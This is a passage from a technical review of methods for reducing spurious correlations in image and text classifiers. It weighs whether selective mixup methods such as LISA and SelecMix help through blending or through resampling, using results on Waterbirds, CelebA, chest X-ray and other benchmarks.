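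That gain must come from blending, because drawing a random partner from the same class does not change the share of each class and group in the data. Teney and colleagues got the best result by combining the two effects, sampling both classes equally and blending within each class. The groups in this dataset are time periods, though, and the test periods do not occur in training. These results therefore show that same-class blending can help with unfamiliar data, but they do not test blending with counter-examples.

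On the other two datasets, the gains from pairing and blending were additive. One of them, **arXiv**, involves sorting the titles of scientific preprints into 172 categories. Even without blending, every pairing rule beat ordinary training, and blending raised the scores further by a roughly constant amount. But on titles from the training period, the unblended pairs did much better than the blended ones.

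The task in **MIMIC-Readmission** is to predict from hospital records which patients will return within 15 days. Balancing the classes helped, and adding blending helped a little more. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. The most successful methods sampled the larger class 64.3% of the time, and at that share blending the records made almost no difference.

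Other results also suggest that resampling causes part of the improvement. On Yearbook and arXiv, accuracy tended to be higher when a rule brought the training data closer to the test data. Teney and colleagues also trained an arXiv model on data resampled to match the class shares of the test set, which nobody could do in practice. Its accuracy was close to the line they had fitted to the other models.

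#### A case in which the two are provably equal

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. They studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained, and compared three remedies. *Downsampling* discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. *Upweighting* keeps every image but weights each group's loss so that all groups count equally. The third blends the network's features for two images of the same class with different backgrounds.

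Their theorem has the same setting as LISA's, with four Gaussian clouds and squared error. The two classes must be equally common, and so must the two groups of counter-examples. The step from one class to the other must also be unrelated to the step from one background to the other, once the shape of the clouds is taken into account. Under these conditions, with unlimited data, the worst-group errors satisfy

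E(ordinary) > E(downsampling) = E(upweighting) = E(blending).

All three remedies give both classes the same average background, so the class averages differ only in the birds, and all three lead to the same boundary between the classes. With ordinary training, the averages still differ somewhat in background.

The practical results are close too. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, converted from the reported errors. The version of Colored MNIST used here has two classes, and 90% of its images have the usual colour.

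| Last layer retrained with | Colored MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.9 | 43.3 | 85.5 |
| Downsampling | 93.0 | 80.7 | 90.1 |
| Upweighting | 94.6 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Blending | 93.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |

On CelebA, the results for downsampling varied by about 3 points between runs, so the order of the three remedies means little. The Waterbirds results are a weak test because Welfert and colleagues retrained on the validation set, where bird and background are already unrelated. The experiment also retrained only one layer on top of fixed features, so it does not test whether blending helps a network learn better features.

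### When more even data makes things worse

If resampling helps because the test data are more balanced than the training data, it should reduce accuracy when the test data are less balanced. Teney and colleagues tested this prediction by swapping the two halves of Yearbook. They trained on the later portraits, where the numbers of men and women are closer to equal, and tested on the earlier ones. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset reduced it after the swap.

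The same reasoning applies to a spurious attribute. If 95% of the birds a classifier is used on also appear on their usual background, the background is a helpful clue, and a network that has learned to ignore it will usually make more mistakes overall. On Waterbirds, for example, LISA lowered average accuracy by about 5 points.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this drawback because it counts a group of 56 training images as much as a group of 3,498. The measure favors balance across groups, so methods that balance the data will do well on it. Teney and colleagues therefore regard much of the improvement on such benchmarks as accidental. Whether the improvement carries over to real use depends on whether the correlation weakens or disappears there.

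### SelecMix against upweighting

The main evidence for blending comes from datasets with very few counter-examples. Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with JTT, which shows the images in its error set more often without blending them. They tried 30 settings of JTT, varying when the first network stopped training and how often the second one saw the error set. The table also repeats LfF's results. LfF gives suspected counter-examples extra weight throughout training. All figures are percentages.

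| Dataset | Counter-examples | Ordinary training | JTT | LfF | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.5 | 62.4 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.4 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 26.1 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 41.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0 | 33.0 | 40.7 | 47.7 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 71.6 |

SelecMix beat JTT by 13 to 21 points, but that gap probably overstates how much blending adds to showing counter-examples more often. LfF doesn't blend either, and it came much closer to SelecMix. On Colored MNIST with 1% counter-examples, LfF gained 28 points over ordinary training, compared with 33 for SelecMix. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same share, LfF gained about 7 points compared with 16, and on BFFHQ about 9 compared with 15.

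JTT and SelecMix also differ in ways other than blending. JTT chooses its error set once, while SelecMix searches for counter-examples in every batch, and the two methods show counter-examples at different rates. For example, if JTT's error set on BFFHQ contained few of the 96 real counter-examples, showing that set more often would have helped little, with or without blending.

#### Why repeating a few images invites memorisation

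Blending is still likely to help when counter-examples are scarce. Under the same-background rule, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 37.1% of the training data, so each photograph appears about 32 times in a pass of 4,795 images. A large network can learn to recognise those photographs instead of learning what a waterbird looks like. Blending makes them harder to memorise by giving each one a different partner and weight every time it appears.

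Extra weight in the loss has the same problem. Once a network classifies every training image correctly and confidently, its loss on each is close to zero, and multiplying that by 50 changes very little. Sagawa and colleagues observed this with Group DRO. Trained to convergence with standard settings, it classified the training images of every group almost perfectly, but its worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training on CelebA. Stopping training early raised these figures to 86.0% and 88.3%.

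In Lee and colleagues' colour experiment, a small pool of counter-examples filling half of each batch did worse than a larger pool shown rarely, which supports the same conclusion. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining (2025)* also supports it. Worst-group accuracy fell dramatically during training on CelebA and CivilComments, both when small groups appeared more often and when they had extra weight. On Waterbirds, extra weight caused only a mild decline.

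Discarding images from the large groups avoids the repetition. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a finding from 2020 that this can work in very large networks where upweighting the small groups fails. On Waterbirds, though, reducing every group to 56 images would leave only 224 of the original 4,795, while blending keeps all 4,795.

Models had less opportunity to memorise their training data in the experiments of Teney and colleagues than in SelecMix's. Their main Waterbirds results come from a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy from each run. They found similar results when they trained the whole network, but only for a few of the methods. Counter-examples also make up 5% of the Waterbirds data, ten times the share in BFFHQ, although the smallest Waterbirds group is tiny. Blending may help more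 when counter-examples are rarer and the network learns its features from scratch.

### How close the existing comparisons come to a matched control

Giannone and colleagues came closest to comparing repetition with blending on the same images. In the 2022 version of *Just Mix Once*, they gave both JTT and their own method the true groups instead of an error set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent with the true groups and with the usual error sets. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction.

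| Images to repeat or blend | Dataset | JTT, repeated | Just Mix Once, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | Waterbirds | 75.9 | 86.1 |
| True groups | CelebA | 57.2 | 85.6 |
| Error set | Waterbirds | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Error set | CelebA | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Error set | MultiNLI | 72.6 | 72.5 |

With the true groups, blending was ahead by 10 and 28 points. With error sets, it was ahead by less than 2 points on the image datasets and was not ahead on text.

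The larger gaps are hard to attribute to blending alone. Giannone and colleagues expected JTT to do badly with the true groups, because it can repeat them too often. Their definition of the groups adds another problem on CelebA, because it counts the 71,629 dark-haired women as a minority alongside the 1,387 blond men. Repeating all of these images mostly adds more dark-haired women to a dataset in which dark hair is already the larger class. Just Mix Once avoids part of this problem by always blending blond men with blonde women.

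The choice of mixing weights also favours the resampling explanation. Just Mix Once first drew the weights uniformly between 0 and 1, and did worse than JTT. It matched JTT only after it changed the weights in half of the training passes to favour images from the error set, which made the blends closer to unblended copies of those images.

On Yao and colleagues' two-class version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ordinary training, 66.0% with upweighting, 71.8% with upweighting and plain mixup, and 73.3% with LISA. By this rough accounting, upweighting alone achieved nine tenths of LISA's gain. Plain mixup added 5.8 points, and choosing which pairs to blend added only 1.5.

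On CivilComments, adding plain mixup to upweighting lowered the score from 69.2% to 66.1%, while LISA reached 72.6%. This seems to favour selective blending. However, Teney and colleagues found that their best rule worked better without blending. The two experiments used different language models, and upweighting does not show each group exactly as often as LISA does, so neither result settles the question for the other experiment.

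#### The run that is missing

The matched control for SelecMix would be easy to run. Setting λ, the first image's share, to zero would leave the partner image unblended, with its own label. This would remove only the blending and keep the same auxiliary model, pairs and number of showings. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that SelecMix implicitly gives counter-examples more weight, but they did not test this version. Teney and colleagues studied only the simplest form of selective mixup and list SelecMix among the methods they did not examine.

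The existing results give conflicting hints about what such a run would show. SelecMix did better than LISA with the same true attribute labels, partly by giving the counter-example a larger share of the blend. Setting λ to zero would increase that share further, so it might work better still.

The experiments of Morerio and colleagues suggest that extra weight on counter-examples would not match the benefit of blending. Their best weights favoured the counter-example only slightly, and adding the blends beat extra weight alone by 5 to 11 points. This is the best evidence that blending itself helps on a heavily biased image dataset, but the comparison was not fully controlled because adding the blends also increased the total influence of the counter-examples.

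A search found no results for the control on SelecMix or later methods of this kind. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing (2025)* applies selective mixup to exams where each question is chosen based on the previous answers. It compares three ways of choosing what to blend: records of the same person, records of similar people with the same attribute, and records from an over-represented group with records from a balanced one. The third did best, but all three versions blend records, so the comparison cannot show whether the balanced records would have helped as much without blending.

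Whether the benefit comes from blending or resampling, both are limited by their dependence on the counter-examples already in the training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on counter-examples that differed from those in training. On Colored MNIST, accuracy dropped substantially for both LISA and deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a balanced set without blending.

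## Does the method hold up on realistic data and against other ways of debiasing?

Most of the evidence so far comes from coloured digits, artificially damaged photographs and birds pasted onto backgrounds. Hwang and colleagues warn that their results on such data don't indicate that SelecMix will work widely in practice. Fewer experiments use ordinary photographs, and the gains there vary a lot.

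### Photographs that nobody altered

Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age, gender and race. They divided each label into two groups and chose a subset of photographs in which one label was correlated with another. The photographs are real, but the correlation was created by this selection. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent.

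| Class | Spurious attribute | Ordinary training | LfF | DFA | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Age | 74.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 77.0 |
| Age | Gender | 92.0 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Race | Gender | 77.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 78.6 |
| Gender | Race | 88.7 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 88.9 |

SelecMix gained 2.9 points in the first task and less than one point in the others, and two of those gains are about the size of the variation between runs. LfF and DFA lost between 4 and 11 points.

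SelecMix had gained 15 points on BFFHQ, where the class is also age and the spurious attribute is also gender, but the two experiments differed in several ways. The UTKFace network was pretrained on ImageNet, and ordinary training reached 92.0%, which left little room for improvement. Hwang and colleagues also used a much milder version of SelecMix, which blended only images of the same class and gave the loss on those blends a tenth of the weight of the loss on the original images. Finally, a network can score well on BFFHQ's test set, but not on UTKFace's, by merely reversing the link between gender and age.

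Morerio and colleagues tested their blending method, with learned weights, on Waterbirds, CelebA and BAR (Biased Action Recognition). BAR has 1,941 photographs of people climbing, diving, fishing, racing, throwing or vaulting. The training photographs show divers in diving suits in natural surroundings, for instance, while the test photographs show diving in places such as swimming pools. BAR has no labels for the spurious attribute, so only overall accuracy is available. All figures are percentages. Group DRO is the only method here that used attribute labels in training.

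| Test images | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Learned blending | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all | 97.3 | 91.2 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Waterbirds, counter-examples | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, all | 95.6 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, counter-examples | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| BAR, all | 53.5 | 62.9 | – | 64.8 | – |

On counter-examples, blending scored 15 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 35 points higher on CelebA. But JTT, which does not blend, came within about one point of blending on both datasets. If the CelebA counter-examples are the 180 blond men in the test set, blending classified only about two more photographs correctly than JTT did.

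The columns may measure different things. The Waterbirds scores of 72.6 and 86.7 exactly match the worst-group accuracies that Giannone and colleagues report for ordinary training and JTT. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on all counter-examples together, so if the blending score covers all of them, the comparison makes blending look better than it should.

The Waterbirds averages are also inconsistent. Half of the test images are counter-examples, so a network that gets 87.7% of them right can reach at most 93.9% overall, less than the 94.7% in the table. Either the counter-example score covers only some of the counter-examples, or the overall score gives some images more weight than others. The large gains over ordinary training hold despite these doubts, but the lead over JTT may not.

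### LISA in an independent benchmark

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, kept the best and repeated it three times. The comparison included plain mixup and LISA but not SelecMix or Just Mix Once.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent when every method could use attribute labels. "Last layer" stands for deep feature reweighting. CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and CXRMultisite are chest X-ray classification tasks.

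| Dataset | Ordinary training | Plain mixup | LISA | Group DRO | Upweighting | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.2 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 | 37.4 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
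| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 22.2 |

LISA's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are close to the 89.2% and 89.3% in its own paper, so its benefit over ordinary training is reproducible, but its benefit over upweighting is not. LISA beat upweighting by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CivilComments, matched it on CheXpert, and did worse on the other four datasets. One would expect this if much of the gain comes from showing the rare groups more often, as Teney and colleagues argued.

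Plain mixup's gain of 9 points on Waterbirds is surprising because Yao and colleagues and Teney and colleagues both found that it lowered worst-group accuracy there. Results from ordinary training varied a lot between runs in this benchmark, with a spread of 4.7 points. Mixup also raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 89.5%, so it may have produced better networks in general. It made results worse on CelebA and CheXpert.

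LISA's advantage over plain mixup depends entirely on the attribute labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, group-based methods could use only the classes, and LISA's scores matched plain mixup's exactly on all 12 datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.5% on Waterbirds, 57.8% on CelebA and 37.4% on CheXpert. Sampling the classes equally often, which needs no attribute labels, reached 74.1% on CelebA and 74.3% on CheXpert, but only 70.0% on Waterbirds. SelecMix and Just Mix Once might have done better than LISA in this setting, since they search for counter-examples themselves.

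CivilComments is a text dataset, and blending has also been used on other kinds of data. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* blends the answer records of people taking an exam.

#### Chest X-rays

Results on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR provide little evidence about reliance on spurious attributes. Yang and colleagues list rare groups in both datasets and a rare class in CheXpert, but no spurious correlation in either. They list one in CXRMultisite, where the largest group has 88.5% of the 338,134 training images and the smallest has 574.

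On CXRMultisite, LISA classified none of the worst group correctly. Its average accuracy was 98.3%, but only because it put practically every X-ray in the larger class, as ordinary training and plain mixup did. This is an odd failure, since LISA's same-attribute rule should make the two classes equally common among the blends. The best of the other methods reached only 27.8%, with a spread of 11 points between runs, so nothing in the benchmark solved this dataset. (The benchmark's summary table lists about 50% for most methods here, apparently on another measure.)

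Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong there. On CheXpert, LISA raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% with ordinary training to 75.6%, but precision for the class where it was lowest fell from 38% to 29%. Group DRO and upweighting both ended at 28%, so the drop probably comes from balancing the groups and has little to do with blending. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across many methods, and it could matter a good deal in diagnosis.

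### Choosing the network without looking at the test set

Accuracy rises and falls during training, so someone has to choose which version of the network to keep. Most of the benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues used have no unbiased validation set, so they followed earlier papers and reported the best test accuracy each run reached. The comparison methods were scored the same way, which keeps the ranking within the paper reasonably fair, although the rule favours any method whose accuracy fluctuates. But a user without unbiased test images can't choose this way and should expect lower scores.

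How much worst-group accuracy falls depends on the stopping rule used instead. For networks trained with many methods, Yang and colleagues compared several rules with the ideal choice, the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Keeping the version with the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average over six datasets, and by 18.6 on CelebA. Keeping the version that did best on its worst *class*, which requires no attribute labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points on average and 5.0 on CelebA.

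The second rule would probably fail on SelecMix's own benchmarks. It works on CelebA because the shortcut hurts one class, blond people, more than the other. In Colored MNIST, every digit has its own colour. If 0.5% of the validation images are counter-examples, as in the training set, a network that uses only colour gets about 99.5% of every digit right, so no class looks bad. A network that had learned shape imperfectly would score lower, and the rule would not select it.

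### Why scores from different papers disagree

Hwang and colleagues report results on Corrupted CIFAR-10, as do Morerio and colleagues. The next table compares their scores for ordinary training and LfF, though Morerio and colleagues copied their LfF scores from Nam and colleagues' original paper.

| Counter-examples | Ordinary training, Hwang and colleagues | Ordinary training, Morerio and colleagues | LfF, Hwang and colleagues | LfF, Morerio and colleagues |
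|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.0 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 59.9 |
| 2% | 31.0 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 49.4 |
| 1% | 26.1 | 22.7 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| 0.5% | 23.3 | 17.9 | 29.4 | 31.7 |

The results for LfF differ by up to 9 points between the papers. The results for ordinary training are higher in the second paper at 5% and lower at 0.5%, so no single correction would make the two papers' results match.

At least two things differ. Morerio and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Hwang and colleagues mention pretraining only for UTKFace. The images also seem to differ. Morerio and colleagues give motion blur and shot noise as examples of the damage in their version, but neither is among the ten types that Hwang and colleagues list.

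These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Morerio and colleagues list SelecMix at 54.0% with 5% counter-examples, 6 points below LfF, but when Hwang and colleagues ran both methods on the same data, SelecMix scored 3 points above LfF. Morerio and colleagues also quote the weaker of two versions, since SelecMix combined with LfF reached 57.0%. They describe SelecMix's scores as coming from a single run, presumably the best, although Hwang and colleagues averaged three runs. The method Morerio and colleagues propose scored 64.7%. It may well be better than SelecMix, but an 11-point lead can't establish that when the set-ups differ so much.

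Scores for the same method on the same dataset also vary between papers. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scores 91.4% in Morerio and colleagues' table and 78.6% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, while JTT scores 86.7% and 72.0%, respectively. LISA trails Group DRO by about a point in the LISA paper but leads it by 10 points in the benchmark, although LISA's own score is nearly the same in both. A new method's one-point gain over a published JTT score may only reflect a different search for settings.

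### When the correlation is weak or rare

The datasets themselves may be misleading. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate both how strongly an attribute predicts the class and how many images carry such an attribute. They measure the strength for each value a of the attribute, such as "water background", by how far it shifts the distribution of classes y:

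ρ(a) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)], summed over the classes.

If a does not affect the class, ρ(a) is zero. The *prevalence* of a bias is the share of the data with a value whose ρ exceeds some threshold.

In Waterbirds, ρ is about 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water (with natural logarithms). Both exceed the threshold of 0.1, so every image carries a biased value. In CelebA, ρ is about 0.18 for men but 0.03 for women, so the prevalence is 42%, the share of men. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the web. They found 15% for COMPAS, a table of predictions about whether convicted people will reoffend.

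They also prove that full prevalence requires the two attributes to be about equally common. If nearly all women were blonde and nearly all blond people were women, there would be about as many blond people as women. In CelebA, 58% of the people are women and 15% are blond. Benchmark builders can make the two shares match, but there is no reason for them to match in data that was simply collected.

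To see whether this matters, Kuang and colleagues rebuilt two familiar datasets with weaker and rarer correlations. The table shows accuracy in percent on balanced test sets.

| Correlation in training | Digits: ordinary | Digits: LfF | Digits: DFA | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: LfF | CIFAR-10: DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Weak and rare | 91.7 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.3 | 55.4 | 56.1 |
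| Strong but rare | 89.8 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| Strong and common | 53.4 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

LfF and DFA helped only in the last row, which corresponds to the usual benchmarks. In every other row, they did 8 to 27 points worse than ordinary training.

The reason lies in images that carry no biased value at all, which Kuang and colleagues call *bias-neutral*. When most images are of this kind, the auxiliary model has no shortcut to learn from them, so it learns the object. LfF then weights each image by

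L_aux / (L_aux + L_main),

where L_aux and L_main are the losses of the auxiliary model and the main network. Suppose the main network's loss is 0.4. A counter-example on which the auxiliary model has a loss of 3 gets a weight of 0.88. A bias-neutral image on which its loss is 0.1 gets 0.2, although that image is a perfectly good lesson in what the object looks like.

Kuang and colleagues' remedy is to cut each picture into patches and shuffle them while training the auxiliary model, which destroys the object's shape. With a weak and rare correlation on the digits, this raised LfF from 69.7% to 91.1%, still slightly below the 91.7% from ordinary training without debiasing.

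They did not test any method that blends images. SelecMix might be less fragile than LfF and DFA, since it kept its accuracy on UTKFace while both of them became less accurate. But the blends had little influence in that experiment, which would limit harm as well as benefit. Morerio and colleagues' method also did no harm on CIFAR-10 photographs without a planted attribute. Neither experiment tested SelecMix at full strength, when it trains on blends alone and its auxiliary model has learned the object.

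### Networks pretrained on more data

Starting from a network pretrained on a very large image dataset can help more than using a debiasing method. Yang and colleagues tested a *vision transformer*, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, after several kinds of pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds when attribute labels are available.

| Pretraining data | Ordinary training | JTT | Last layer |
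|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million labelled photographs | 51.2 | 52.6 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million labelled photographs | 69.9 | 73.8 | 87.2 |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million photographs with text | 40.4 | 40.4 | 78.2 |
| LAION-2B, 2.3 billion photographs with text | 39.6 | 46.9 | 75.5 |

Pretraining on the Instagram photographs instead of the smallest labelled collection raised the score of ordinary training by 31 points, and JTT no longer helped. But a larger pretraining set did not always help, since the two networks pretrained on photographs with text did worse than the one pretrained on only 1.2 million labelled photographs.

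Retraining the last layer still added 5 points to the Instagram network and 36 to 38 points to the two trained with text. So all of these networks had learned useful features of the birds that ordinary training did not fully use. Yang and colleagues did not test plain mixup or LISA on these networks. If the main weakness is in the last layer, blending would have to outperform retraining that layer, which takes less computation and does not alter the images.
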